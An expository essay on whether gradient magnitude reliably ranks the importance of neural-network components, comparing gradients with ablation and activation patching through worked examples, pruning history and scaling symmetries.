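# Does gradient magnitude show how important a model component is to a prediction?

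## Components, gradients and interventions

The gradient of a neural network's output with respect to one of its internal parts is the rate at which the output changes when that part changes slightly. It is a common measure of how much the part matters. Engineers who want to shrink a network use it to choose what to delete. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what a trained network computes internally, use it to find the parts behind a given behaviour. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "component attribution" for the general task of scoring each part of a model by its influence on an output. A more direct way to score a part is to change it, rerun the network and measure how the output changes. The two approaches can rank parts in opposite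 orders, even when the output is a sum of only two terms.

### From input to metric

A network turns an input into an output through a fixed series of steps, and one run through them is called a forward pass. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes the network as a graph in which each node computes a value from the values of earlier nodes, and the last node's value is the output. A component is any node or group of nodes that a researcher can alter separately from the rest. Its activation is the value it produces on a particular input, and its weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it computes that value.

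A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, represents text as tokens (words or pieces of words), each with its own vector of numbers. Each layer adds to these vectors. Attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, usually called an MLP, transforms each token's vector separately. Researchers choose how finely to divide the model into components. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model used in much of this work, has 156 components if you count heads and MLP blocks, and roughly 37,000 if you count the neurons inside the blocks.

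A language model outputs a score, called a logit, for each token that could come next. Ranking components requires reducing these logits to a single number, the metric. For the prompt "When Anna and Tom sat down, Anna passed the salt to", an example of the much-studied indirect object identification task, a natural metric is the logit difference, the logit of "Tom" minus the logit of "Anna". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust this metric most when several disagree, partly because components add to logits roughly linearly. Probability is not linear in the logits, so adding 2 to a logit can raise an answer's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Accuracy doesn't change until the effect is large enough to flip the answer.

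Accuracy also has no useful gradient, because it changes only in jumps and its derivative is zero everywhere else. Researchers therefore have to differentiate something smoother, usually the loss (the error that training minimises), and may then compare the gradient of the loss with an intervention's effect on accuracy.

### One backward pass

Suppose a network's metric is y = 10a + 0.1b, where a and b are the activations of two components. If a = 0.01 and b = 50 on some input, then y = 0.1 + 5 = 5.1.

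Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients, starts at y and works back towards the input. Here y is the sum u + v, where u = 10a and v = 0.1b. A small increase in either u or v raises y by the same amount, so the derivative of y with respect to each is 1. Since u changes ten times as fast as a, the derivative with respect to a is 1 × 10 = 10, and the same calculation for b gives 1 × 0.1 = 0.1.

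The same step works in a network of any depth. Each later node that takes a component's value as an input contributes the derivative at that node times the local rate at which the component affects it, and the derivative at the component is the sum of these products. Because the algorithm moves backwards, it has already computed the later derivatives by the time it needs them, and a single sweep reaches every component. Weights take one more multiplication. If a = wx, for a weight w and an incoming value x, then the derivative with respect to w is the derivative with respect to a times x, which here is 10x. When an activation is a vector or the weights form a matrix, the gradient has one entry for each number, and researchers often condense it into its norm, called the gradient magnitude, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

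The gradient of y with respect to a is 100 times as large in magnitude as the gradient with respect to b, so a ranks first by gradient magnitude. Setting only a to zero lowers y from 5.1 to 5.0, a change of 0.1. Setting only b to zero lowers y from 5.1 to 0.1, a change of 5. This change is 50 times as large, so b ranks first when the components are compared by zeroing their activations.

The gradients are correct, but they give the change in y per unit of change in a component, and a changed by only 0.01 while b changed by 50. Multiplying each gradient by the size of its component's change gives the effect on y, which is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 for a and 0.1 × 50 = 5 for b. This product is the first-order estimate, and it is exact here because y is a linear function of a and b. In a real network the function curves, so the estimate has an error that, for small changes, shrinks with the square of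 the change.

The gradient norm and the gradient multiplied by the activation are both called gradient importance. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes them as two common versions of one technique. In the example, the two measures rank a and b in opposite orders.

### Ablation and activation patching

Setting a and b to zero was an intervention, and zero is only one of the values a researcher could have put there.

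Zero ablation replaces an activation with zero and reruns everything downstream. It is the test to use for measuring how much the metric drops when a component contributes nothing. However, a zero activation is slightly unusual for a trained network. If a component has always produced values near 50, the later layers have adapted to them, and a zero may disrupt those layers in ways that have little to do with the component's function. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that an activation of zero has no special meaning. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) adds that zeroing can take the model well outside its usual range of internal states.

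Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over some set of inputs. This keeps whatever is constant across the set, so it measures only how much the metric depends on what the component computes for this particular input. Resample ablation instead uses the activation from another input drawn at random and averages over many draws. The two methods can give different results because, as *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes, mean ablation averages the activations, while resample ablation averages the effects.

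In activation patching, the researcher deliberately chooses the other input. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt with one activation replaced by the saved one, and measures how far the metric moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for each component shows which ones carry the difference between the prompts. A component that detects only that the sentence is in English will score zero, because both prompts are in English. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would find the components that detect language but not those that detect the landmark.

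The direction of the swap also matters. Putting an activation from an altered ("corrupted") prompt into a run on the original prompt tests whether the original activation was necessary for the answer. Putting an original activation into a run on the corrupted prompt tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer. If the model needs both components A and B to get the answer, corrupting either one is enough to prevent it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back.

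To see how much these choices matter, suppose the small example has only two possible inputs. On both, b = 50. On the first, a = 0.01, as before, and on the second, a = 0.61, so the average of a is 0.31. All the changes below are for the first input.

| | a | b | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of y | 10 | 0.1 | a |
| Change in y, zero ablation | −0.1 | −5 | b |
| Change in y, mean ablation | +3 | 0 | a |
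| Change in y, patching from the second input | +6 | 0 | a |

Component b supplies a constant offset, which accounts for nearly all of y on the first input but none of the difference between the inputs. Whether b is important depends on which of these one wants to explain, and computing the gradient more carefully won't settle that.

### Choosing the replacement value

Li and Janson try to remove some of this freedom. They argue that researchers ablate a component to find out how well the model could have done without it, so the replacement should be the one that does the least damage. Their method, optimal ablation, replaces the component's activation with a constant a*, the value of a that minimises the expected loss E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]. Here M(X) is the intact model's prediction on input X, M(X, a) is its prediction with the component's activation held at a, and L measures the distance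 between the two predictions.

The reasoning distinguishes two kinds of damage, deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes the information the component carried about the input. Spoofing inserts false information, which makes the model treat the input as a different one, or as one unlike any in its training data. Li and Janson describe a classifier that tells two inputs apart by one component alone. If the information vanished, a sensible model would put probability one half on each label, for a loss of about 0.69. If the component instead takes the value that belongs to the other input, the model puts probability one on the wrong label and the loss is infinite. Only the first loss is very informative about what the component contributed.

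In the small example, with squared error as the loss, the optimal constants are the averages, 0.31 for a and 50 for b. Li and Janson show that mean ablation and optimal ablation coincide for squared error when the rest of the computation is linear. Averaged over both inputs, zero ablation gives a loss of 18.6 for a and 25 for b, while optimal ablation gives 9 for a and 0 for b. All of b's apparent importance under zero ablation, and about half of a's, therefore came from using zero as the replacement value.

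The mean can also be a poor choice in real networks, which are not linear. Li and Janson ablated each of the 156 heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task and measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones. The average loss was 0.0584 with zero ablation, 0.0559 with resampling, 0.0405 with the mean and 0.0035 with the optimal constant. The definition of the optimal constant more or less guarantees that it gives the lowest loss, but not that the gap is this large. For the median component, optimal ablation produced 11.1% of the loss that zero ablation did, which suggests that most of the loss under zero ablation comes from spoofing.

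Optimal ablation may still not be the true measure of importance. Li and Janson concede that there may be no rigorous way to single out one correct measure, and that replacing a component with a well-chosen constant might activate mechanisms the model does not normally use for the task.

Activation patching results also depend on how the input is corrupted and which metric is used. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) corrupted factual prompts for GPT-2 XL by adding random noise to the subject's name or by swapping in a different subject, then restored the original MLP activations five layers at a time. The effects peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was hardly visible with swapped names. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the two corruptions picked out different sets of attention heads. With swapped names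 on that task, measuring logit difference revealed both of the known heads that work against the right answer, while measuring probability revealed only one.

### What each method costs

Researchers use gradients because running the intervention of interest on every component takes more compute. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) explain in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that activation patching a model with N components requires N separate interventions on every prompt. For the 156 components of GPT-2 small and 500 prompts, that is 78,000 patched runs. Patching individual neurons would take over 18 million runs, in a model that is tiny by current standards. Zero and mean ablation scale in the same way, and optimal ablation takes even more compute because each constant needs its own optimisation.

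One backward pass computes the gradients for all N components. Attribution patching multiplies each component's gradient by the difference between its activations on the two prompts, which gives a first-order estimate of the patching effect. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair, however many components there are. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, describe patching every component individually as potentially prohibitive for the largest models. Attribution patching's estimates can be badly wrong, but researchers can use them to choose which components to test by intervention.

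### Comparing two rankings

Most studies that check gradients against interventions report a rank correlation. Spearman's coefficient is the ordinary correlation between the components' positions in the two rankings. Kendall's is the share of component pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings, minus the share that appear in opposite orders. Both coefficients are 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for a full reversal. In the example, both are −1 because there are only two components, and they are in opposite orders under gradient magnitude and zero ablation.

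A rank correlation ignores how far apart the scores are, and it counts a misordering among fifty irrelevant components as seriously as one among the few that matter. Interventions also don't agree perfectly with each other, so a gradient score's correlation with one of them should be judged against the correlations between interventions. Li and Janson ranked the same 156 components by a form of activation patching that swaps the names in the prompt for random ones, and compared that ranking with the ones from ablation. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. A gradient score that reached 0.6 against one intervention would therefore agree with it about as well as some respectable interventions agree with each other.

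### The question in exact form

Whether gradient magnitude shows importance thus has no answer until someone specifies the gradient quantity, the intervention it is compared with and the metric, for a particular network and set of inputs. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) observes that studies often leave the replacement value, the metric and the set of reference inputs implicit. The choice of gradient quantity tends to be left implicit too. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, states these choices explicitly. Ye takes the norm of the loss gradient with respect to a component's weights, adjusts it for the number of weights, and uses Spearman correlation to compare it with the effects of mean and zero ablation on the share of sequences the model gets exactly right. Someone testing attribution patching would instead multiply the gradient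 at the activation by a difference in activations, and compare the result with the effect of activation patching on a logit difference. A failure in one of these tests need not carry over to the other.

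## The argument that important components receive large gradients

The usual case for ranking components by gradient magnitude starts from deleting a component, replaces the deletion with a very small reduction, and ends with the size of the gradient. Written out, it has four premises:

1. A component's importance is the change in the metric when a researcher removes the component.
2. Removing the component means turning a gate on its output from 1 to 0.
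3. The derivative of the metric with respect to the gate, taken at 1, approximates the change from turning the gate to 0.
4. Gradient magnitude puts components in the same order as the gate derivative does.

Premises 1 and 2 are choices about what to measure, and together they amount to choosing zero ablation. To use mean ablation instead, we can apply the gate only to the activation's deviation from its mean, and the rest of the argument stays the same. Premises 3 and 4 are claims about the network, and either can be false while the other is true.

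### The derivative of a gate

Multiply a component's activation A by a number m before the rest of the network receives it. At m = 1 the network runs normally, and at m = 0 it undergoes zero ablation. Let F(m) be the metric at each setting of the gate. Raising m slightly, by dm, moves the i-th entry of the activation by A_i dm, and this changes the metric by g_i A_i dm, where g_i is the gradient for that entry. Adding up the entries and dividing by dm gives

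F′(1) = Σ g_i A_i

The gate derivative is therefore the gradient multiplied by the activation. Removing the component changes the metric by F(0) − F(1), which a linear approximation at m = 1 estimates as −F′(1). In the earlier two-component example, the gate derivatives exactly equal the drops in the metric from zero ablation.

The same holds for any metric that is linear in the gate. If F(m) = c + km, the slope is k everywhere, so the prediction and the true change are both −k. For a smooth curve, Taylor's theorem adds a correction:

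F(0) − F(1) = −F′(1) + ½F″(ξ), for some ξ between 0 and 1

A ranking can survive large corrections, provided they don't change the order.

Attention heads come close to the linear case when the metric is a logit. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) scores heads by what they add directly to the logits and leaves out their effects through later layers. Under that simplification, a head's contribution to the answer's logit is linear in its gate. The loss is still not linear in the gate, and the derivation gives only a first-order match between the score and the rise in loss from ablating the head.

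In *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026) apply the same expansion to whole layers. The first-order term is again a gradient times an output, and the estimate is most reliable for layers with small outputs. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) considers removing several heads at once. It bounds the increase in loss by the sum of the heads' first-order scores plus a quadratic term, which depends on the curvature of the loss and the size of the weights and activations. Removing the heads with the smallest scores keeps the first-order sum low but doesn't specifically limit the quadratic term.

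Premise 4 goes a step further, from the sum Σ g_i A_i to gradient magnitude. The sum equals the norm of the gradient, times the norm of the activation, times the cosine of the angle between them. Gradient magnitude keeps only the first factor. It is sure to rank components in the same order as the sum when their activations are similar in size and lie at similar angles to their gradients. In the example, the activations a and b differ greatly in size. The next section covers how much activation sizes differ among real components.

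### Mozer and Smolensky's relevance measure

The first three premises go back at least to *Skeletonization* (Mozer and Smolensky, 1988). Mozer and Smolensky wanted to trim trained networks, partly so that people could describe what was left with a few rules. They considered judging a unit by its outgoing weights but rejected the idea because the effects of large weights can cancel, and the units that receive them may be near saturation or have only weak connections of their own. A unit may also produce nearly the same value on every input, in which case a constant could replace it.

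They defined the relevance of unit i as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. Measuring this for every unit takes a pass through the training set per unit, so they looked for something cheaper. They multiplied each unit's output by a coefficient α, its "attentional strength", which equals 1 for an ordinary unit and 0 for an absent one. The derivative of the error E at α = 1 is the limit of

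(E(γ) − E(1)) / (γ − 1)

as γ approaches 1. Mozer and Smolensky then assumed that the equality still holds approximately at γ = 0. The ratio there is −(E(0) − E(1)), so the relevance is roughly −∂E/∂α. The coefficients always stay at 1 and exist only on paper, and a variant of backpropagation computes the derivatives for all units together. Because the derivative fluctuated a great deal during training, they used a running average that gave the newest value a weight of 0.2.

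Premise 3 rests entirely on the assumption about γ = 0, which they supported with simulations. In *Fault Tolerance of Pruned Multilayer Networks*, Segee and Carter (1991) called the assumption a "gross approximation" but found that it worked tolerably well. In small networks that they trained to compute a sine, the estimate correlated well with true relevance, although the size of a unit's weights was about as good a guide and needed no extra pass.

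A constant unit, which Mozer and Smolensky had worried about, can still get a high relevance when α is set to 0, as b does in the earlier example. Their procedure partly compensates by retraining the network after each removal, so the remaining units may learn to make up for the removed one.

#### Why they changed the error function

Mozer and Smolensky trained their networks on squared error, as was usual at the time, but measured relevance with the absolute difference between target and output, which they called a linear error function. Suppose the target is 1 and the output is 0.99α, where removing the unit changes α from 1 to 0. The absolute error then rises by 0.99, from 0.01 to 1, and the derivative at α = 1 gives the same figure. The squared error rises from 0.0001 to 1, but its derivative gives an estimated rise of only 0.0198. The slope of the squared error is proportional to the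 remaining error, so it approaches zero as the network approaches a perfect fit, however much its units contribute.

In one of their demonstrations, a network with two hidden units was trained to turn its output on when inputs A and B were both on, or when all four inputs were off. One unit learned the rule, which accounts for fifteen of the sixteen possible inputs, and the other learned the exception. Averaged over 100 runs, the estimated relevance was 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit. With squared error, the estimates were 0.029 and 0.033, which wrongly ranks the exception unit higher. The network always learned the exception last, so nearly all the remaining error and gradient came from that one case.

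#### How good the estimates were

Mozer and Smolensky compared the estimate with true relevance on a network in which input A alone determined the output. Inputs B, C and D correlated with the output at 0.6, 0.2 and 0. The network could have ignored everything except A, but its trained weights followed the correlations, at 3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01 for A to D. Removing A raised the error by 5.36, and removing any other input barely changed it. The estimate was 0.46 for A and between −0.03 and 0.01 for the rest. The straight-line estimate therefore ranked A first but gave it less than a tenth of its true relevance.

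In a harder task, networks classified toy trains as eastbound or westbound from seven features, though two were enough. Trimming the inputs from seven to two left a sufficient pair in all 100 runs, whereas random removal would do so 9.5% of the time. This is impressive, but the networks were retrained after each cut, so the result tests the whole procedure of trimming and retraining. Networks trimmed from eight hidden units to four also solved a logic task every time, while networks that started with four failed in 17% of runs. This difference mostly reflects the benefit of having spare units early in training.

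### Scoring attention heads

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, put the same gate on the attention heads of a transformer. They wanted to remove heads from anywhere in the model, and searching through all the possible combinations was impractical. Their score for head h is

I_h = E|∂L/∂ξ_h| = E|A_h · ∂L/∂A_h|

where ξ_h is the gate, A_h the head's output, L the loss, and E an average over examples. The second form is the gate derivation again, and Michel and colleagues note that it is equivalent to an existing pruning method based on a Taylor expansion. Computing it takes a forward and a backward pass on each example, so it is no slower than training.

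Michel and colleagues added the absolute value to Mozer and Smolensky's measure and found it crucial, because without it examples with large positive and large negative contributions cancel. With the absolute value, however, the score no longer estimates a head's effect on the average loss. A head that raises the loss by 1 on half the examples and lowers it by 1 on the other half scores 1, though it has no effect on the average. The score also cannot distinguish helpful heads from harmful ones. When Michel and colleagues removed the 96 self-attention heads of a translation model's encoder one at a time, only eight removals changed translation quality by a statistically significant amount, and four of those improved it.

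They also divided each head's score by the norm of all the scores in its layer, following earlier work on pruning. The gate argument doesn't require this step, which changes how heads in different layers compare. Using the normalised scores, they could remove 20% of the heads in the translation model and 40% of those in BERT, a 2018 language model, without a noticeable loss of performance. Removing heads in this order worked better than removing them in the order of their individually measured effects. Neither ordering is guaranteed to work for removing forty heads together, because that is a different intervention from removing each one alone.

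*Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) still applies the score, including its layer normalisation, to the heads of diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. The score is easy to confuse with plain gradient magnitude. Ye cites Michel and colleagues for the practice of pruning by gradient magnitude, but their score includes the activation. Ye's own measure, the norm of the gradient for a component's weights, does not, and Ye grants that it captures sensitivity to changes in the weights more than a component's direct contribution to the output. Evidence against Ye's measure counts against premise 3, premise 4 or both, but doesn't by itself count against the head score.

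### Dropping the activation

*LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024) argues for using the gradient alone. The method explains vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and treat them as tokens. An attention map records how strongly each token draws on every other. *LeGrad* takes the gradient of a class score with respect to each layer's attention map, sets negative values to zero, averages over heads and layers, and displays the result as a heatmap over the image.

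The supplement, published in 2025, gives the reasoning. If s is the class score and δA a small change to the attention map A, then

s(A + δA) ≈ s(A) + ⟨∂s/∂A, δA⟩

where the brackets mean multiplying entry by entry and adding up. From this *LeGrad* concludes that the magnitude of ∂s/∂A is a proxy for the influence of each part of the attention map on the decision. The expansion contains a product, however, and the conclusion keeps one factor. It follows if every entry changes by the same amount. It doesn't follow for removal, where an entry of 0.5 moves five hundred times as far as an entry of 0.001. A large gradient at the smaller entry means that attending more to that patch would raise the score, which is different from the model having relied on the patch.

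Bousselham and colleagues leave the activation out because activations in different layers have different ranges, so a sum over layers of gradient times activation may mostly reflect whichever layer has the largest values. They suggest this is why GradCAM, an older method that multiplies the two, improved only from 8.72 to 9.51 at locating objects when it was combined across layers. *LeGrad* reached 48.38 on the same measure. They also observe that some tokens receive a lot of attention while their gradients stay near zero, so a large activation on its own is no better a sign of importance than a large gradient. The gap between GradCAM and *LeGrad* is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two methods also take their gradients at different places in the network. These tests also concern only regions of an image, so they don't show that removing the heads with the largest gradients would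 do the most damage.

Training methods make the same simplification for whole heads. *Optimal Hydra* (2026), on training a shared model across many separate clients, starts from a head score that adds up the squared gradients of the query, key and value weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine which tokens the head attends to, and the value matrix determines what information it carries over from them. The paper then keeps only the value term because it dominates the sum. In one example, a head ranked high by its query and key gradients but low by both its value gradient and the total. When squared gradients are on different scales, the largest scale always dominates their sum, so the value term's dominance leaves open whether the value matrix should determine a head's score.

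### A second argument, from learning

There is another reason for taking large gradients seriously, and it has nothing to do with removal. In plain gradient descent, training changes the weights of a layer by −ηg, where g is the gradient of the loss for those weights and η is a small step size. To first order, the loss then changes by

ΔL ≈ −η‖g‖²

Here the magnitude of the gradient is the right quantity, with no activation missing from the formula, because the distance moved is itself proportional to the gradient. The layer with the largest gradient is the one where the next step reduces the loss most. (Optimisers such as Adam rescale the steps, so the exact formula changes.)

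Tian, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *GRASS*, use gradient size to save memory in fine-tuning, the further training of a model on a particular task. They update only a few layers at a time and choose them at random, with higher odds for layers whose gradients have recently been large. Across three language models, average accuracy on arithmetic problems was between 0.6 and 4.2 points higher than with a method that chooses layers uniformly. The advantage depended on continually remeasuring the gradients. When Tian and colleagues fixed the odds at the start of training, accuracy on the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 59.59% to 56.59%, practically the same as with uniform choice. They appropriately describe the gradient norm as a sign of "importance for optimization".

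The size of a component's gradient doesn't show how much the current prediction depends on that component. Suppose a network computes y = wx, with w = 0, x = 1 and a target of 1. The gradient of the squared error with respect to w is −2, so raising w would reduce the error. But removing the weight changes nothing, because it is already zero. After training, w = 1 and the gradient is zero, but removing the weight changes the output from 1 to 0.

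In larger models, too, the layers that training changes most are not necessarily the ones the model depends on most. Abbes and colleagues measured each layer's Necessity, which is how much the loss increases when the layer is bypassed, and its Plasticity, which is how much fine-tuning changes its weights. In every transformer they tested with up to 14 billion parameters, the two rankings of layers were negatively correlated. These models depended most on early layers, while fine-tuning changed late layers most. At 32 and 70 billion parameters, the correlation was near zero. In Mamba-style models, which carry a running state through the text instead of using attention, it was positive.

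In the transformers, layers with a large mean squared gradient tended to be necessary and to receive smaller updates. The first-order formula covers one small step, whereas Plasticity measures the total distance a layer has moved by the end of training. A layer where the loss is steep and sharply curved may have little room to move. Abbes and colleagues treat these gradient measurements as coarse supporting evidence, but the measurements do make it harder to use a large gradient to predict which layers training will change most.

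In a longer-term version of the learning argument, layers that receive large gradients throughout training learn more and so end up mattering more. Ahmad, Cao and Yun (2026), in *CascadeFormer*, summed each layer's gradient norms over all of training and compared the totals with how much performance dropped when the layer was removed afterwards. The rank correlation was 0.62 in a 16-layer language model and 0.83 in an image classifier. They then tested whether gradient magnitude caused this importance by rescaling the gradients during training so that every layer's gradient had the same norm. The late layers, which normally receive small gradients and matter little, became even less important.

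Ahmad and colleagues propose that the number of routes by which gradients reach a layer matters more than the size of the gradients. When they repeated late layers several times with shared weights, which adds routes, those layers became more important. But repetition also gives each layer more of the forward computation to do, so this experiment is weaker evidence for their explanation than the rescaling is against magnitude as a cause.

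### What a zero gradient guarantees

If no path leads from a component to the metric, the metric does not depend on that component's activation. The gradient of the metric with respect to that activation is therefore exactly zero on every input, and no intervention on the component changes the metric.

The other guarantee concerns the path an intervention takes. Moving the gate from 1 to 0 passes through every value between, and the total change is the accumulated slope:

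F(1) − F(0) = ∫₀¹ F′(m) dm

If the slope is zero all the way, the effect is zero. The same holds for activation patching, with a straight line from the old activation to the new one in place of the gate. So whenever an intervention has an effect, the gradient is nonzero somewhere along the way. This requires a continuous metric, so it applies to logits, probabilities and the usual losses but not to accuracy.

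A backward pass on the intact model gives the slope of the metric F(m) only at m = 1. A zero slope there doesn't guarantee that the component is disconnected or that removing it is harmless. With F(m) = (1 − m)², the slope at 1 is zero, but turning the gate to 0 raises the metric from 0 to 1. If the size of F″ never exceeds K, removing a component with zero slope at m = 1 changes the metric by at most K/2. A nonzero slope doesn't guarantee that removal has an effect, either. With F(m) = m(1 − m), the slope at 1 is −1, but removal changes nothing because the metric rises and then returns to its starting value as m goes from 1 to 0.

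## What else sets the size of a gradient

Premise 4 is that gradient magnitude ranks components in the same order as the gate derivative, which is the gradient multiplied by the activation. One way to test this is to change a network without changing its predictions. Each component's importance to those predictions should then stay the same, and so should any score that measures it, but gradient magnitude often changes a great deal. Some of these changes to the network also change the gate derivative, which is a problem for premise 3.

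### Rescaling a neuron

ReLU, a common activation function, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A single neuron f = v·relu(wx) with w = 2, v = 3 and x = 1 outputs 6. The gradient with respect to w is vx = 3, and the gradient with respect to v is relu(wx) = 2. Multiplying w by 10 and dividing v by 10 leaves f unchanged for every x, because relu(cz) = c·relu(z) for any positive c. But the gradient with respect to w falls to 0.3 and the gradient with respect to v rises to 20, so v now has the larger gradient. Weight times gradient is 6 for both weights, before and after the change.

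Likewise, the neuron's activation rises from 2 to 20 while its gradient falls from 3 to 0.3, and their product stays at 6. Zero ablation lowers f by 6 in both versions. Mean ablation and activation patching also give the same results in both, because the replacement values grow tenfold too. In a network with many ReLU neurons, each neuron can have its own c, so rescaling can put the nonzero activation gradients in any order of size without changing any prediction.

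*Symmetry Teleportation for Accelerated Optimization* (2022) describes a training method that exploits this freedom. The method interrupts gradient descent at scheduled points and moves the weights to the setting with the largest gradient among those that a symmetry of the network can reach. *Continual Optimization with Symmetry Teleportation for Multi-Task Learning* (2025) writes this step as choosing the transformation a that maximises ‖∇L(a·θ)‖², where θ are the weights and every permitted a leaves the loss L unchanged. The step increases the gradient without changing what the network computes.

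Attention heads have a similar symmetry. A head multiplies its input by a value matrix and later by an output matrix, so multiplying the first matrix by c and dividing the second by c leaves the head's output unchanged but changes the gradients on both matrices. *Optimal Hydra* scores a head by the gradient on its value matrix alone, so this rescaling would change the head's score. The gradient at the head's final output is safer because the rescaling doesn't affect it.

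Wang (2026), in *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, and Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, both build on the ReLU symmetry. Asiaee uses it to argue that two networks that compute the same function should get the same ranking of their parts. He tested the variance of a neuron's activation, a score some pruning methods use. After he rescaled neurons by factors between 0.01 and 100, the overlap between the sets of neurons the score would keep fell to 0.35, against about 0.33 for sets drawn at random. When he multiplied the variance by the squared size of the neuron's outgoing weights, the sets were identical. He didn't test gradient magnitude, but it fails the same requirement for a closely related reason. It changes with the rescaling factor, and multiplying it by the activation would cancel that change, as including the outgoing weights did for variance.

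The objection that nobody rescales real networks like this has some force. Wang uses the fact that under gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps), the squared output weight of a ReLU neuron minus the squared norm of its input weights stays constant throughout training. Neurons that start out balanced therefore stay balanced, which makes comparing the gradients of similar neurons less arbitrary than the algebra alone suggests. But the comparison still depends on the network's initialisation, and there is no reason to expect an attention head and an MLP block to share a scale.

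Multiplying by the weight doesn't always help, either. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) points out that networks with batch normalisation, which brings activations to a standard size, also have a scaling symmetry. Multiplying all the weights that feed a normalised unit by a positive constant c doesn't change the unit's output. Differentiating f(cw) = f(w) with respect to c at c = 1 gives Σ w_i g_i = 0, so weight times gradient sums to zero over those weights however much the network depends on the unit.

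#### Scale and learning

The scale of the weights does affect later training. In *Path-SGD*, Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2015) took image classifiers with two hidden layers of 4,000 units, picked 2,000 units at random, and multiplied each one's incoming weights by a large factor while dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor. The rescaled networks started with the same predictions as the originals but trained far worse, often with errors too large to fit on the plots. Small weights receive large gradients, so one step can change them by much more than their own size while hardly changing the large ones.

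In Wang's experiment, the scale of the initial weights determines which neuron becomes important. Eight neurons learn to imitate a single target neuron, and all start with the same input direction and the same contribution of one eighth. In one version, their weights are scaled alike, and they still contribute equally at the end. In the other, one neuron starts with a large output weight and small input weights, and the other seven start with the reverse. That neuron learns the whole target and the contributions of the others go to zero, though the final predictions are the same as in the first version.

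By Wang's formulas, the gradient on the favoured neuron's input weights at the start of training is about 256 times as large as the gradient on any other neuron's. Those weights are also 1/256 the size of any other neuron's, so their direction turns about 65,000 times as fast. The model is idealised and assumes Gaussian inputs, but it separates the two arguments for gradient magnitude. The large gradient correctly identifies the neuron that will matter later, even though all eight neurons matter equally at this point.

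### Weights in a chain

Let f = w₁w₂w₃, with values 0.1, 1 and 10, so that f = 1. The gradient on each weight is the product of the other two:

| | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Gradient | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Weight × gradient | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Drop in f when set to zero | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Setting any one of the weights to zero makes the output zero, so the three are equally important by zero ablation, but their gradient magnitudes differ by up to a factor of 100. Each gradient equals f/w_i, so smaller weights have larger gradients. A chain with all three weights equal to 1 has the same output and three equal gradients.

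In real networks, a layer's depth also affects the size of its gradient. The gradient at a layer is a product of the slopes of everything after it, so it can grow or shrink from layer to layer because of other parts of the network. In small transformers that learn to sort, gradient norms fall with depth.

The tie in the third row of the table is one case of a general law. *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues, 2020) proved that in a plain ReLU network without biases, the sum of weight times gradient is the same for every layer, and the sum over the weights going into a neuron equals the sum over the weights coming out of it. The law covers any set of weights whose removal would disconnect the input from the output, as long as every weight in the set is needed to separate them. A transformer layer doesn't form such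 a set, because information can pass around it, so its score can differ from its neighbours'.

### Confident predictions

The metric also affects the size of the gradient. Most language models and classifiers train on the cross-entropy loss, which is L = −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the model gives to the correct answer y. The probabilities come from the logits z through the softmax function, p_k = exp(z_k)/Σ exp(z_j), so

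L = −z_y + log Σ exp(z_j)

Differentiating with respect to the logit z_k gives

∂L/∂z_k = p_k − t_k

where the label t_k is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the rest. For a component with activation A, the chain rule then gives

∂L/∂A = Σ (p_k − t_k) ∂z_k/∂A

Every term in the loss gradient contains a predicted probability minus a label. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.999, this difference is −0.001 for the correct answer, and the differences for all the wrong answers add up to 0.001. The gradient is then close to zero for practically every component, including the ones that produced the answer. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) adds that on such examples, any noise left over from training can easily dominate the loss gradient.

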